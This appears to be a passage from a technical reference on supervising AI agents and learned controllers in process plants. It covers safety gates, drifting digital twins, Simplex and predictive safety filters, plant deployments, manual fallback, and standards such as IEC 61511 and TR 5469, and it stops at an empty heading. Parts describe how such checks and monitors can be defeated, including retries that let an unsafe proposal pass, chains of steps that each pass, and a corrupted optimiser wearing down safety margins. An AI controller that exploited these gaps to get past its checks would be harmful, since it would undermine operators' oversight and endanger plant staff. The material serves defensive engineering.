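*From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study from the same group, looked more closely at what happens after a rejection. It tested GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini on a simulated set of mixing tanks and a simulated reactor. The monitoring system identified each fault for the agents, so the tests left out much of the difficulty of diagnosis.

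On the mixing tanks, GPT-4.1-mini handled all 50 runs with a fault and GPT-4o-mini handled 41. On the reactor, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in 28 of 30 runs and GPT-4o-mini in 23. A run counted as a failure if the conventional fallback took over, even if the fallback kept the reactor running, so these are success rates for the agents and not for the whole system.

The models differed most clearly when the reactor's cooling valve stuck near its closed position. GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in all ten runs, typically after about two retries. GPT-4o-mini succeeded in four, and it never recovered in a run that needed a retry. Feedback can correct a small mistake, but a model that misunderstands the situation may keep proposing variations of the same bad action.

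Retries also give a bad proposal more chances to pass, just as repeated trials do for an updated model. If a check wrongly accepts 5% of unsafe proposals and its errors are independent, it has about a 19% chance of accepting at least one of four. In their tutorial, Vyas and colleagues recommend telling the model which limit it broke and by how much, and stopping when the same category of failure recurs. Stopping then would hand the agent's work to the fallback sooner.

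### Stronger models and sequences of safe-looking actions

More capable models do better, but their tests expose another gap. Alhazmi used Claude Sonnet-5, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in the simulated plant where three of 156 runs ended in a trip. Before each setpoint change, the study ran an exact simulator of the plant, including the current disturbance, six hours ahead and compared the result with leaving the plant alone.

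In one of the three runs that tripped, GLM-5.2 responded to a disturbance that needed no action. It made five changes between hours 4.0 and 9.6, and each passed the checks. Together they set off a slow oscillation that drained a downstream vessel and tripped the plant at hour 16.5. The last six-hour simulation would have ended just before that, at about hour 15.6. A longer simulation might have revealed the trip, but checking one action at a time cannot predict what the agent will do next.

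Claude Sonnet-5 at its higher reasoning setting avoided a trip in all 39 runs, both with the checks and without them. With the checks in place, the simulation rejected none of its proposals over 468 decisions, and the fixed checks rejected three for slightly oversized steps. A test with so few bad proposals shows little about how well the checks would catch one. In the whole study, the simulation rejected only two proposals, both from Sonnet-5 at its lower setting in a run that still tripped. However, another passage of the paper reports no rejections in that run.

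Alhazmi proposes blocking the agent whenever the plant would stay within its limits without the agent's help. In a small pilot with four scenarios, the agent ran the plant without handing over to an operator 41% of the time under a cautious version of this rule, down from 100%. Plant managers would have to decide whether an agent that hands over so often is still worth having.

Rosenthal (2026), in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, found a similar gap on a simulated distillation column. DeepSeek-V4-Flash proposed purity setpoints every five minutes, and a gate simulated the next 30 minutes under each proposal and checked the result against nine limits. In some runs, the agent took the column's current, slightly wrong purity as its new target. The column then drifted a little further from the correct purity, and the agent moved its target to match.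 The gate passed each early step because it broke no limit within the 30 simulated minutes.

The gate contained the damage but did not bring the column back to its target. In one run without the gate, the lighter component rose from its target of 1% of the bottom product to 69%, whereas the gate stopped the rise just below the gate's 3% limit. After a rejection, the gate reused the last accepted setpoint, which was already wrong, and it rejected the agent's attempt to return to the target. The behaviour had appeared in six of ten runs, and it appeared in none after a one-line change to the agent's instructions.

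Rosenthal's gate blocked 590 of 1,839 proposals, but 534 of those blocks happened because the column's normal target lay exactly on a safety limit. In 221 cases, the gate replaced the target with the same value. Another 51 blocks ended the run because there was no earlier setpoint to use, and 318 replaced a setpoint that was off target. Engineers therefore need to set a gate's limits with room around normal operation, or the gate will interrupt a healthy plant.

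Conventional control remains a strong alternative. When disturbances hit Rosenthal's column, the ungated agent's error was about ten times that of a model predictive controller. But the agent had about a third of the controller's error when bringing the column to its targets from unusual starting conditions.

### When the simulator no longer matches the plant

Suppose a heat exchanger cools a reactor, and the largest temperature difference available is 30 K. When clean, the exchanger has a UA of 50 kW/K and can remove 1,500 kW. Fouling has since reduced UA to 40 kW/K, so it can remove only 1,200 kW, but the twin's process model has drifted from the plant because it still uses the clean value. When an agent proposes a production increase that would require 1,400 kW of cooling, the twin approves it with an apparent 100 kW to spare. The 200 kW that the exchanger can't remove then heats the reactor.

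If the agent plans with the same twin, the optimiser's curse makes this worse, because the agent tends to choose actions that the twin overrates. Alhazmi notes this dependence in his own study, which used one simulator for both the agent and the check. Drift can also undermine fixed rules. A rule that requires a recorded temperature will accept a reading from a thermometer that has slowly gone out of calibration, unless it also requires comparison with a second instrument.

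In *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used a language model to tune the controller for roll-to-roll machines, which pass a continuous sheet of material over a series of rollers and must hold the sheet's tension steady. The model did not operate the machine directly. The researchers deliberately used an inaccurate simulator. Each change had to respect the motors' limits, improve performance in simulation and stay accurate when the simulator's parameters varied within a set range.

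A second simulation stood in for the real machine. Its friction was 15 units, compared with 10 in the simulator used for checking, and Li and colleagues put the parameter errors at 8.3% to 50%. The first controller's tension error averaged 0.38 newtons in the checking simulator and 2.36 newtons in the second simulation, where the random disturbances were also stronger. After two rounds of adjustment, the error in the second simulation had fallen by 55.7% to 1.04 newtons. In another test, in which the machine sped up, the error fell by 82.4%.

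The improvement came from measuring the machine's response and adjusting again, so a wrong simulator can still be useful when a poor first attempt does no harm. Uneven tension in a sheet of film is less serious than an overheated reactor. Li and colleagues do not report how often the check approved a change that made the "real" machine worse. The mismatch also stayed fixed, unlike drift, which grows. All the tests were simulated, although the paper's summary mentions a laboratory-scale system.

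Alhazmi's pilot tested a different mismatch, in which the simulator left out the current disturbance. The share of time the agent ran the plant without handing over control fell from 100% to 85%. The pilot covered only four scenarios and one model, so it shows that such an omission can matter but not how much error a check can tolerate.

Engineers can make a twin's checks more conservative by simulating each action under several plausible conditions. If they repeated the exchanger check with UA anywhere from 35 to 50 kW/K, the exchanger would remove only 1,050 kW in the worst case and the proposal would fail. However, the plant then gives up production that a clean exchanger could support, and the range still has to include the true UA.

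The twin also needs to be monitored for drift. After each action, software can compare the predicted response with the measured one, as both Alhazmi and the tutorial by Vyas and colleagues suggest. If the difference grows, the check is no longer a reliable test of the agent's proposals. The agent should then lose its authority, and the plant should switch to its fallback until engineers have found the cause.

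## Which designs keep a wrong model from causing an accident?

Taking authority away from a drifting model works only if somebody notices the drift in time. A more cautious design restricts what a wrong model can do to the plant even if nobody does. The table lists five such designs, and the last column gives the condition that each one's guarantee depends on.

| Design | What it guarantees | What has to be true |
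|---|---|---|
| Limits on commands | No command is too large or changes too fast | Every combination of permitted commands is safe |
| Simplex | A simple controller takes over while it can still keep the plant safe | Engineers have worked out correctly when that is |
| Predictive safety filter | Every command leaves a safe way out | The filter's process model is right, or wrong by no more than a known amount |
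| One-way data export | The model's output cannot reach the controls through that link | There is no other route back |
| Separate shutdown system | The plant stops at a fixed limit, whatever the model does | The limit suits the process, and the equipment works |

### Limits on commands

The simplest design puts a floor and a ceiling on each command:

applied setpoint = min(max(requested setpoint, floor), ceiling)

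Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) call this clamping in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*. Engineers usually also limit how fast the setpoint can move. In the earlier reactor example, the controller holds 170 °C and a separate trip acts at 180 °C. Suppose an AI component may choose any setpoint from 165 to 172 °C and move it by at most 0.5 °C every ten minutes. The setpoint cannot pass 172 °C however wrong the AI's model is, and it takes about half an hour to get there. A plant needs both kinds of limit, because without a ceiling the small steps could raise the setpoint by 3 °C an hour. The limits also have to be in the conventional control system, where the AI component cannot change them.

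These limits bound the command but not the reactor's temperature. If the controller relies on a soft sensor that reads 4 °C low, a permitted setpoint of 172 °C brings the reactor to 176 °C. Commands that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. If an AI component may set both feed and coolant anywhere between 80% and 120% of normal, it can combine the most feed with the least coolant, which gives each tonne of feed a third less cooling than usual.

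A plant that is within its limits now may be unable to stay there. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which has not hit anything yet but cannot stop in time. Similarly, if a reactor is at 176 °C and rising by 1 °C a minute, and full cooling takes five minutes to stop the rise, the reactor will reach 181 °C even if full cooling starts immediately. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish the constraint set, which contains every state within the limits, from the smaller safe set, which contains the states from which a given controller can keep the plant within the limits indefinitely.

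### Simplex: a simple controller takes over

The Simplex architecture switches controllers before the plant leaves the safe set. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) presented it in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* as a way for plants to try new control software safely. They describe a factory that never adopted an improvement proven in a pilot plant because the last change to its control code had stopped the process completely, and the line manager did not want to risk another.

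The standard protection at the time was to run identical software on several computers and follow the majority. This does not protect against a design error, because every copy contains it. Majority voting also creates what Sha and colleagues call the upgrade paradox. An upgrade installed on a minority of the computers has no effect because it is outvoted, but if it is installed on a majority and has a bug, it brings down the system.

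Simplex uses different controllers instead of identical ones. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), which applies the idea to deep learning, lists three components: a high-performance controller that comes with no guarantee, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that chooses between them. Suppose the reactor's monitor checks once a minute and the safe controller applies full cooling, which takes five minutes to stop a rise. If the temperature T could be rising by as much as r degrees a minute by the next check, the monitor leaves the learned controller in charge only while

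T + 6r ≤ 180

The six minutes consist of one minute until the next check and five for the cooling to work. The monitor switches at 174 °C when r is 1 °C a minute, but not until 178.8 °C when r is 0.2 °C a minute.

The safety argument does not depend on any property of the learned controller, so it holds even if that controller is badly trained, drifting or malicious. Sha and colleagues demonstrated this with a computer that balanced a pendulum upright. They invited audiences to put bugs into the control software while it ran, and report that the changes could improve the control but not degrade it. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied the design to plasma-enhanced chemical vapour deposition, a standard step in making semiconductors.

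This bears on the earlier dispute about whether a self-updating model keeps its validation. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers do not have to repeat the safety verification when the main controller changes, because it covers only the mechanism that overrides the controller. A plant with a sound Simplex arrangement could therefore retrain its controller every week without reopening the safety case for each version. Hobbs and colleagues add that the mechanism should increase confidence in a controller that already deserves some, not replace that confidence. A plant that switches to its backup every hour also gains little from the learned controller.

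The backup can be much less capable than the controller it replaces. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats this difference as fundamental to Simplex. In a process plant, the backup might be the existing PID loops with cautious setpoints, or a shutdown. Sha and colleagues made the safety controller optional and intended it for equipment that does not fail safely by itself. A conveyor is usually safe once it stops, but a chemical reactor may still need cooling.

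The best-documented rescue by a system of this kind comes from aviation. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell more than 9,000 feet in under ten seconds. The instructor called over the radio three times. Then an automatic system, which had been fitted to the jets less than two years earlier, levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The unreliable main controller in this case was the pilot. The rescue shows that the principle works in service, but a fighter's response to its controls is much better known than a fouling heat exchanger's and changes much less from month to month.

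### Filters that change a command as little as possible

Simplex takes all control away from the learned controller, even if a slightly smaller command would have been safe. A predictive safety filter changes only as much as it has to. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, designed one for reinforcement-learning controllers. At every step, the filter solves this problem:

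minimise ‖u_AI − u₀‖ over the planned commands u₀, u₁, …

subject to, at every step i of an N-step plan:

- x₀ = the plant's present state
- xᵢ₊₁ = f(xᵢ, uᵢ)
- xᵢ stays within the plant's limits
- uᵢ stays within what the equipment can do
- x_N lies in S

Here u_AI is the learned controller's command, and f is a process model that predicts the next state from the present state and the command. S is a set of states from which a known, simple controller can keep the plant safe indefinitely. The filter searches for a plan that stays within all limits, ends in S, and starts with a command u₀ as close as possible to u_AI. The plant receives u₀, which equals u_AI whenever a safe plan can start with u_AI. The filter then measures the plant again and repeats the calculation. If it finds no new plan, it follows the rest of the last one, which ends in S.

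Suppose the reactor is at 177.5 °C and the learned controller wants to heat it by 1.5 °C over the next minute. The equipment can reduce the heating rate by at most 0.5 °C per minute each minute, so even the fastest slowdown would take the temperature to 179, 180 and then 180.5 °C, past the 180 °C limit. The filter reduces the command to 1.33 °C, so the temperature can rise to 178.8, 179.7 and then 180 °C and level off. A Simplex monitor would have switched to full cooling.

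The filter only has to find a safe command, which Wabersich and Zeilinger note is generally easier than finding the best one. It can also check a human operator's commands. Both points make it attractive for plants where the AI component changes often. However, the filter depends on the plant model f at every step.

### A filter's model can drift too

Suppose the reactor's cooling surfaces foul, and the equipment can now reduce the heating rate by only 0.3 °C a minute each minute. The filter's model still uses 0.5, so the filter approves the same command of 1.33 °C. The temperature peaks at about 181.2 °C and the reactor trips. Measuring again each minute does not prevent this, because by the next measurement the equipment is already slowing the heating as fast as it can. A Simplex monitor has the same weakness. If fouling makes full cooling take eight minutes to stop a rise, a monitor using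 the rule T + 6r ≤ 180 switches three minutes too late.

In a later paper, *Predictive control barrier functions*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) acknowledge that minor deviations from the model can make a filter fail. If a disturbance pushes the plant into a state from which the filter can find no safe plan, the filter gives no usable command when the plant most needs one. Their remedy lets the plan break the limits temporarily, at a penalty, and steers the plant back to states from which a safe plan exists. They demonstrate the recovery in simulations of a simple linear system and a vehicle. The method helps after an unexpected disturbance, but it still calculates the recovery with the same process model.

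*SAFTER* (2026) proposes a filter for robots and vehicles facing unfamiliar conditions. It states that its safety theorem applies to the filter's model of the system, so the theorem does not cover a plant that behaves differently. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) warns that a mismatch between model and plant can lead a filter to correct commands in an inconsistent direction. In a reactor, for example, cold feed first cools the contents and later heats them as it reacts. A filter whose model left out the reaction would respond to a rising temperature by adding feed, which would later heat the reactor further.

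A safety filter can become outdated even if it has no explicit model. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a filter that learns from experience which commands are safe. In a simulated tracking task with heavy noise, it never broke a limit, while a conventional predictive filter could not find a feasible plan. But the task used a double integrator, the textbook model of a mass moved by a force, which does not foul or age as industrial equipment does. A filter trained on a clean heat exchanger learns how a clean exchanger behaves, so it can be wrong once the exchanger fouls.

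A filter fitted to the same records as the learned controller will share its errors. The same problem arises when an agent uses one digital twin both to plan and to check its actions. *GURU* (2026), a design for supervising AI agents in critical operations, describes using different designs as the established defence against shared faults in nuclear plants' digital controls. This suggests basing the filter on a simple physical model with pessimistic values and, where possible, giving it its own sensors.

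### Robust margins and what they cost

The usual solution, as with a digital twin's checks, is to design for a range of conditions instead of one. If the filter in the example assumes that the heating rate might fall by as little as 0.3 °C a minute each minute, it reduces the command of 1.5 °C to about 1.07 °C, which is safe for both the clean reactor and the fouled one. Wabersich and Zeilinger's 2018 filter applies the same idea using probabilities. It surrounds the planned path with a tube that should contain the real path with a chosen probability, and tightens the limits as the tube widens further into the future. The tube's width is based on data, so it covers the errors that were likely when those data were collected.

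*RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) adds a drift monitor to Simplex. The original design may not work after damage changes how the equipment behaves, because its switching rule describes the undamaged equipment. The monitor continuously estimates the gap between the equipment's behaviour and the model's. Control passes to the backup when that gap exceeds a threshold or when the equipment is about to leave the safe set. The backup is built to cope with an imperfect model. In the paper's example, damaged wheels increase the friction on a cart that balances a pendulum.

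The proof requires that engineers know bounds on the mismatch in advance and that there is a minimum time between failures. It also assumes that no sensor or actuator fails, so it doesn't cover a thermometer that slowly goes out of calibration, which is one of the most common causes of drift in a plant.

Another approach narrows the range as the plant runs. The filter in *Adaptive Model Predictive Safety Certification for Learning-based Control* (2021) starts with a set of possible values for the unknown parameters and updates the set as data arrive. The guarantee holds if the true value was in the set at the start. The proof assumes that this value is fixed, so it fits an exchanger whose UA is unknown but constant better than one that is fouling. If the filter ruled out UA values below 48 kW/K after a month of clean running, the guarantee would not cover a later fall to 45.

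Margins reduce production every day, even when the model is right. The soft sensor in the earlier example may read up to 4 °C low. To keep the real average temperature 10 °C below the trip in the worst case, the plant must run at a setpoint of 166 °C instead of 170 °C. If each degree were worth 1% of output, the plant would lose 4% of its output all year. If monitoring reliably caught the drift before it passed 1 °C, a setpoint of 169 °C would be enough, and the loss would fall to 1%. Better drift detection therefore increases production as well as safety, and managers under pressure to raise output may find the production gain more persuasive.

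Whatever range engineers choose, the plant will eventually meet something outside it, and the protection behind the filter has to deal with that.

### Separation

One-way data export sends measurements out of the control network through a device that physically cannot carry signals back, such as an optical fibre with a transmitter at the plant end and only a receiver at the other. A model on the receiving side cannot send the plant a command through this link, even if it drifts or is hacked. This suits predictive maintenance and other advisory uses, but it rules out closed-loop control. Someone has to carry model updates and advice back by another route, and a bad recommendation can still affect the plant if an operator enters it.

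The guarantee also fails if there is a second cable, and networks are often less separate than their owners believe. *Only 13% of OT Network Segments Are Fully Isolated* (Kovacs, 2026) reports research by the security company Forescout, which found that operational equipment often shares network segments with other business devices. Forescout sells products that address this, so it has an interest in the finding.

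A physically separate shutdown system compares a measurement with a set value and uses no process model while it runs, so a learned model's drift cannot affect its decision. That makes it the strongest of the five designs, provided the earlier conditions on sensors, bypasses and access hold. But engineers used a model of the process to choose the set value. Suppose a vessel is safe up to 200 °C, and after a trip the reaction keeps heating it by 3 °C a minute for five minutes before the cooling takes hold. Engineers set the trip temperature at 180 °C, so the vessel peaks at 195 °C. If a new catalyst raises the heating rate to 5 °C a minute, the vessel reaches 205 °C with the same setting. A change to the process can therefore make a working trip act too late, and no test of the trip equipment would reveal this.

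### What plants have installed

Companies describe several working systems, though in very uneven detail. Everything in the last two columns of the table comes from the companies themselves.

| Site | Authority | Reported result | Reported safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENEOS Materials, Japan: trial in 2022, formal adoption in 2023 | Moves two valves on a distillation column | About 40% less steam than manual control | Rule-based limits, existing alarms and interlocks, return to the ordinary control system |
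| Google data centres: advice from 2016, direct control by 2018 | Adjusts cooling equipment every five minutes | About 30% less energy for cooling | Narrowed operating range, local check of each command, operators can leave AI mode |
| Borouge, Abu Dhabi: pilot described in 2026 | Ran a furnace and a gas redistillation unit in specific failure scenarios without human intervention | No figures | "Defined safety parameters" |
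| Chevron's El Segundo refinery, California: described in 2026 | Recommends responses to critical alarms | Less alarm fatigue and more precise responses, without figures | Gives advice only |

Google's data centre system is now dated, but it set a pattern that later projects followed. It began by advising operators and took direct control two years later. A neural network in the cloud chose the settings, and the data centre's own control system checked them before applying them. However, overheated servers are much less dangerous than an overheated reactor.

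The descriptions of Borouge and El Segundo come from Rahul Negi, an executive at the automation supplier Honeywell, in ManufacturingTomorrow's *Why 2026 Will Redefine Manufacturing Autonomy*. Borouge is the more ambitious of the two because it deals with equipment failures, when drift and missing training data matter most. But Negi gives no dates or success rates and does not name the failures. A system that handles the failures chosen for a pilot may not handle unanticipated ones.

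All four rely on familiar protection: limits, a conventional fallback or a person. None of the companies mentions a predictive safety filter or a mathematically proved switching rule in its account, so there is little public record of these designs in process plants, although they have the strongest theory behind them. The companies have also published little about how their own designs performed.

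### Falling back on people

Many of these safeguards end with an operator taking over, so the agencies' warning about fading manual skill matters here. At ENEOS, operators used to adjust the two valves about 35,000 times a year, but someone hired after the controller took over may never have adjusted them by hand.

Practice can preserve the skill, but it reduces the savings from the AI. If five crews each run the column by hand for eight hours a month, the AI is off for 40 of about 730 hours, and the plant loses between 5% and 6% of those savings. Simulator training is cheaper, but a simulator, like any other model, drifts away from the plant if nobody updates it.

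An often-cited figure is that only 15% of industrial sites could keep running by hand for more than 48 hours. It comes from the 2026 survey of industrial control security that SANS, a cybersecurity training company, published on 10 November. Zorz (2026) reports in *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* that SANS asked 696 practitioners whether critical processes could sustain safe production in manual mode without central control. Fifteen per cent said fully, 34% said partially, and 40% did not know.

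The question was about losing the whole central control system, which is much worse than losing an AI component. ENEOS operators who switch off the learned controller still have the distributed control system, with its screens, alarms and control loops. The 15% therefore doesn't measure how many plants could cope without their AI. It is relevant to plants where the AI and the central controls could fail together, for example in a cyberattack.

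The answers are also self-assessments by security staff, and Hinton (2026) notes in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* that seven vendors sponsored the survey. The 40% who did not know may be the most useful finding, because a plant can find out by trying. Only 29% test their resilience plans at least once a year, and 16% have never formally tested them. In a separate, smaller survey, every security executive who answered expected production to continue if the company's business IT were fully compromised, yet only 58% of their programmes require plant managers and frontline operators to attend the drills. Among practitioners, 68% said that losing one or two key people would delay the response or put it at severe risk.

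An earlier SANS survey, from 2023, found that 56% of organisations had an exercised, documented plan for running in a reduced or manual capacity during a cyber incident. The difference between the two figures does not show a decline, because having a plan is much easier than running safely by hand for more than two days.

Time is the other constraint. Suppose the reactor's backup is a person who needs 20 minutes to notice the problem, understand it and start full cooling. The switching rule becomes

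T + 25r ≤ 180

If the temperature rises by 0.2 °C a minute, the learned controller must hand over at 175 °C instead of 178.8 °C. At 1 °C a minute, it must hand over at 155 °C, below the normal operating temperature, so a human backup cannot protect this reactor against a rise that fast. An automatic controller should take over first and hold the plant steady, which gives the operator time to find out what went wrong.

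### Should AI ever be part of the protection?

Sinclair Koelemij (2026), a consultant with more than 45 years in process automation, argues in *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process* that an autonomous system should never be both optimiser and protector. Process safety starts from the assumption that every operator, controller and sensor will eventually be wrong, so the controller cannot be its own last line of protection. In his view, an AI component may optimise, advise and coordinate, but it must not change trip settings or shutdown logic, or suppress or bypass a safeguard.

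His argument also applies to deliberate attacks. An attacker who corrupted an optimiser's objective could make it adjust the plant in small, plausible steps, each acceptable alone, until little safety margin remained. If the same system also assessed the plant's safety, that assessment would be corrupted too.

Koelemij goes further and requires that protection layers be deterministic and separate from adaptive or probabilistic decision-making. Testability is a better reason to keep learned models out of the protection than independence or determinism. Engineers can test a trip set at 180 °C with readings of 179 and 181, but no practical number of tests covers what a network with dozens of inputs will do in an emergency that its training data did not contain. A second learned model could still be independent of the one running the process, and a frozen neural network is deterministic because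 it always gives the same output for the same input.

The opposing argument is that fixed limits miss some problems. Imubit, which sells AI optimisation to process plants, argues that conventional safety systems respond only after a measurement has passed its threshold, handle gradual problems poorly, and cause unnecessary shutdowns. The pump described earlier supports the general point, since its flow and power readings looked suspicious only in combination. A learned detector can monitor hundreds of such relations at once and may give a warning hours before any single limit is reached.

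Some of that advantage does not require machine learning. An engineer who knows that flow and power should rise together can write and test a fixed rule that compares them. Machine learning helps with patterns that nobody has thought to write down, but those are also the hardest to validate.

False trips are the larger obstacle. A detector that checks the plant every minute runs about 525,600 checks a year. If it wrongly triggered a shutdown once in every 100,000 checks, the plant would have about five false trips a year, and staff might well disable the detector. The same error rate would be tolerable if the detector only raised an alarm.

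Imubit says its product never alters or bypasses the safety system's logic, which is close to Koelemij's position. On the same web page, it also promises to turn static safety systems into "adaptive protection layers" and describes "adaptive logic" that refines setpoints as equipment ages. A buyer should ask which setpoints those are, because permission to adjust an operating target is very different from permission to adjust a trip setting.

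A plant can get some of the benefit of a learned detector by letting it add protection but never remove it. The fixed trip keeps its own sensor and logic, and the plant shuts down if either the fixed trip or the detector triggers. If the detector misses a hazard, the plant is still as safe as it was before, as long as nobody has relaxed the fixed limit because of the detector or relied on it in the risk assessment. Shutdowns and restarts carry their own risks, so a plant would do better to use the detector first as an alarm, then let it reduce production, and connect it to a trip only after its record shows that false alarms are rare enough.

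## What do standards, laws and official guidance require?

The December 2025 guidance that paired drift with safety bypasses is voluntary. Binding duties come from process-safety law and newer European rules on machinery and AI. Companies commonly follow functional-safety standards to show they comply. These rules cover who must review a change and what must stay separate, but they don't limit how far a process model may drift, so each company has to choose and justify its own limit.

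### What the December 2025 guidance asks for

CISA and its partner agencies first ask companies to consider whether an established method without AI would do the job. If a company chooses AI, it should test the system in stages. Early tests can use simple simulations, which are quick to repeat. Later tests should use realistic equipment outside production, such as a real controller connected to a simulated process. The system should go into the working plant only after these tests, and testing should continue there.

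Once the system is running, the agencies want the company to log its inputs and outputs and to keep a list of AI components and everything that relies on them. One soft sensor may feed a controller, an alarm and a production report, so engineers who find that the sensor has drifted can use the list to see what else is affected.

The guidance also recommends setting safe operating bounds, partly to detect drift, and thresholds at which the plant returns to non-AI control. Operators should limit active control by AI without a person in the loop. Where AI updates control logic, the plant should build in points at which a person must step in. The agencies suggest passing recommendations from advice-only systems through the plant's existing change-management process.

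The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions, because the models can invent plausible but false information. This is advice, not a ban, and the agencies do not define a safety decision. Deciding whether to trip a reactor is clearly one. Changing setpoints to avoid a trip might be another, and language models did this well in Alhazmi's simulations. A strict reading of the guidance would rule out this use, but a looser one would allow it as ordinary supervision.

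The agencies recommend that contracts require suppliers to explain which AI features a product contains and where the models run, to report any sign that the AI can give improper advice, and to let the operator switch AI features off. The agencies do not list notice of a new model version, but a plant should require that too, because an unannounced replacement can look like sudden drift.

### What the guidance leaves out

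The guidance contains no measure of drift, no threshold for it and no procedure for bypassing a safety function. In its fictional generator project, the company wants 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and a warning 30 days before a failure, and it caps network use at 80% of bandwidth, but it sets no limit on how wrong a prediction may be before staff stop relying on it.

The monitoring example has a similar weakness. It applies statistical process control to a predictive-maintenance system, looking for outliers in the predicted downtime. That would catch a model that suddenly forecast a year of downtime, but not one that kept giving its usual forecasts when a bearing began to wear faster. Detecting this kind of drift requires comparing the forecasts with what actually happened to the bearing.

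Leaving the numbers out is defensible because the guidance covers dams, water works, power grids and factories, and an error of 2 °C may be trivial in one plant and dangerous in another. The agencies could still have asked every owner to write down a measure, a limit and the name of the person who acts when the model exceeds that limit.

Their advice on updates is harder to defend. They tell operators to keep refining models with new plant data and to validate them in simulation before deployment. But they do not explain which updates need a formal safety review, although an update can make a model worse.

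Published criticism has focused on whether plants are ready for AI. Digital Watch's *NSA warns AI poses new risks for operational technology* reports that experts think companies must fix existing problems in their industrial systems before adding AI. This objection is sound for plants that have such problems, since a plant with badly calibrated transmitters cannot set a meaningful limit on a model's error. The agencies themselves also acknowledge that current international AI standards mostly address office and business computing.

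### Independence, bypasses and changes under IEC 61508 and IEC 61511

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes the two main standards. IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in any industry, and IEC 61511 applies its principles to process plants. National law determines whether a company must follow them. Many regulators treat them as good practice, so a company that departs from them should expect to explain why.

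IEC 61511 requires the ordinary control system to be separate from the safety instrumented system, to the extent needed to keep the safety functions intact, unless the company designs the control system to the safety standard as well. In practice, a learned controller belongs in the ordinary control system. It then doesn't need to be certified as a safety device, but the company may claim little risk reduction from it in the risk assessment.

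The standard requires a key lock or password to prevent unauthorised bypasses, in addition to the log and compensating measures described earlier. A password does not stop an AI component that runs under an operator's account, so the component needs its own account without bypass rights.

Before anyone changes a safety instrumented system, the company must analyse how the change could affect safety, obtain authorisation, and repeat any design and testing steps it affects. IEC (2010), the current software part of IEC 61508, also places requirements on any organisation that modifies safety-related software. If a learned model were part of a trip, each retraining would therefore need this process. The requirement does not directly apply to a model that only adjusts setpoints, even if it often pushes the plant towards a trip.

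IEC's *Functional safety* (2026), issued in June, collects all the parts of IEC 61511. The set's date does not show whether the requirements changed, so a plant should compare the edition of each part with the one it uses.

### How the standards bodies classify AI

The most detailed treatment of AI in this field is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report known as TR 5469. It informs engineers but sets no requirements. It covers three uses:

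- AI inside a safety function
- conventional safety functions that protect equipment controlled by AI
- AI as a tool for designing safety functions

A trip that relies on a soft sensor belongs to the first group, a learned controller with a separate trip belongs to the second, and a language model that writes trip logic belongs to the third.

India has adopted the text unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The text contains an example classification with four main levels of use. The plant examples in the table are illustrations.

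| Level | Role of the AI | Plant example | Learning while in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Part of a safety system | A soft sensor that can trip a reactor, or a model that diagnoses faults in the trip's equipment | No |
| B | Used only to develop a safety system | A language model that drafts trip logic | No |
| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | A learned controller that changes how often the trip must act | No |
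| D | Outside the safety function and separated so that it has no effect | A model that forecasts sales of the product | Yes |

Level C matters most for the learned controllers discussed so far. The document's example of level C is AI that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system, as a drifting controller does. Under this scheme, such a controller may learn before it goes into service but not while it is running, even though it has no access to the trip. This is much stricter than the agencies' advice to refine models continuously.

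The text is not fully consistent on this point, because another passage calls only for very careful consideration before using a system that changes its own behaviour at levels A to C. A company could also argue that strict limits on a controller's commands, or a Simplex arrangement, move the controller to level D. The company would then have to show that the limits prevent the controller from changing the demand rate. Limiting commands does not show this if the controller relies on a drifting soft sensor.

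A second scale sorts the technology by how well engineers can assure its safety. Existing safety standards are enough for class I, such as a simple linear formula whose constants an engineer set by hand. Class II needs additional methods. When the report came out, no known set of methods could reduce the risk of class III sufficiently. Deep-learning models are more likely to be in class II or III. A class III model therefore has no recognised route to approval at levels A to C, but any class is acceptable at level D because the separation provides the safety.

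### How TR 5469 treats drift

The document distinguishes data drift, which is close to what this reference calls input shift, from concept drift. It defines concept drift as a change in the relation between inputs and output that comes with a change in the inputs, but its own example contradicts this. In the example, a model judges how close an operator may safely stand to a machine, and somebody speeds the machine up. The safe distance grows, but the distance readings look the same as before. The example is right and the definition is too narrow. A plant that followed the definition literally might look only for changed inputs and miss a fouled heat exchanger, which can change the relation without changing the inputs.

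The recommendations are more useful. The document advises engineers to identify likely sources of drift in the risk analysis, before the model goes into service, and to plan measures against them. It also advises them to plan from the earliest design stage how to update the model, how to tell whether an update is safe to make at a given moment, and how to detect a failed update. Its suggested methods for detecting drift include the Early Drift Detection Method (EDDM), although EDDM is poorly suited to soft sensors.

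Engineers can usually test a measure in conventional safety software against each hazard separately, but training data added to deal with one hazard may weaken a learned model's response to another. Engineers who retrain a model on records from a fouled heat exchanger therefore need to repeat the tests for start-up, sensor failure and low load, even though they did not intend to change how the model handles those conditions.

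### Standards still in preparation

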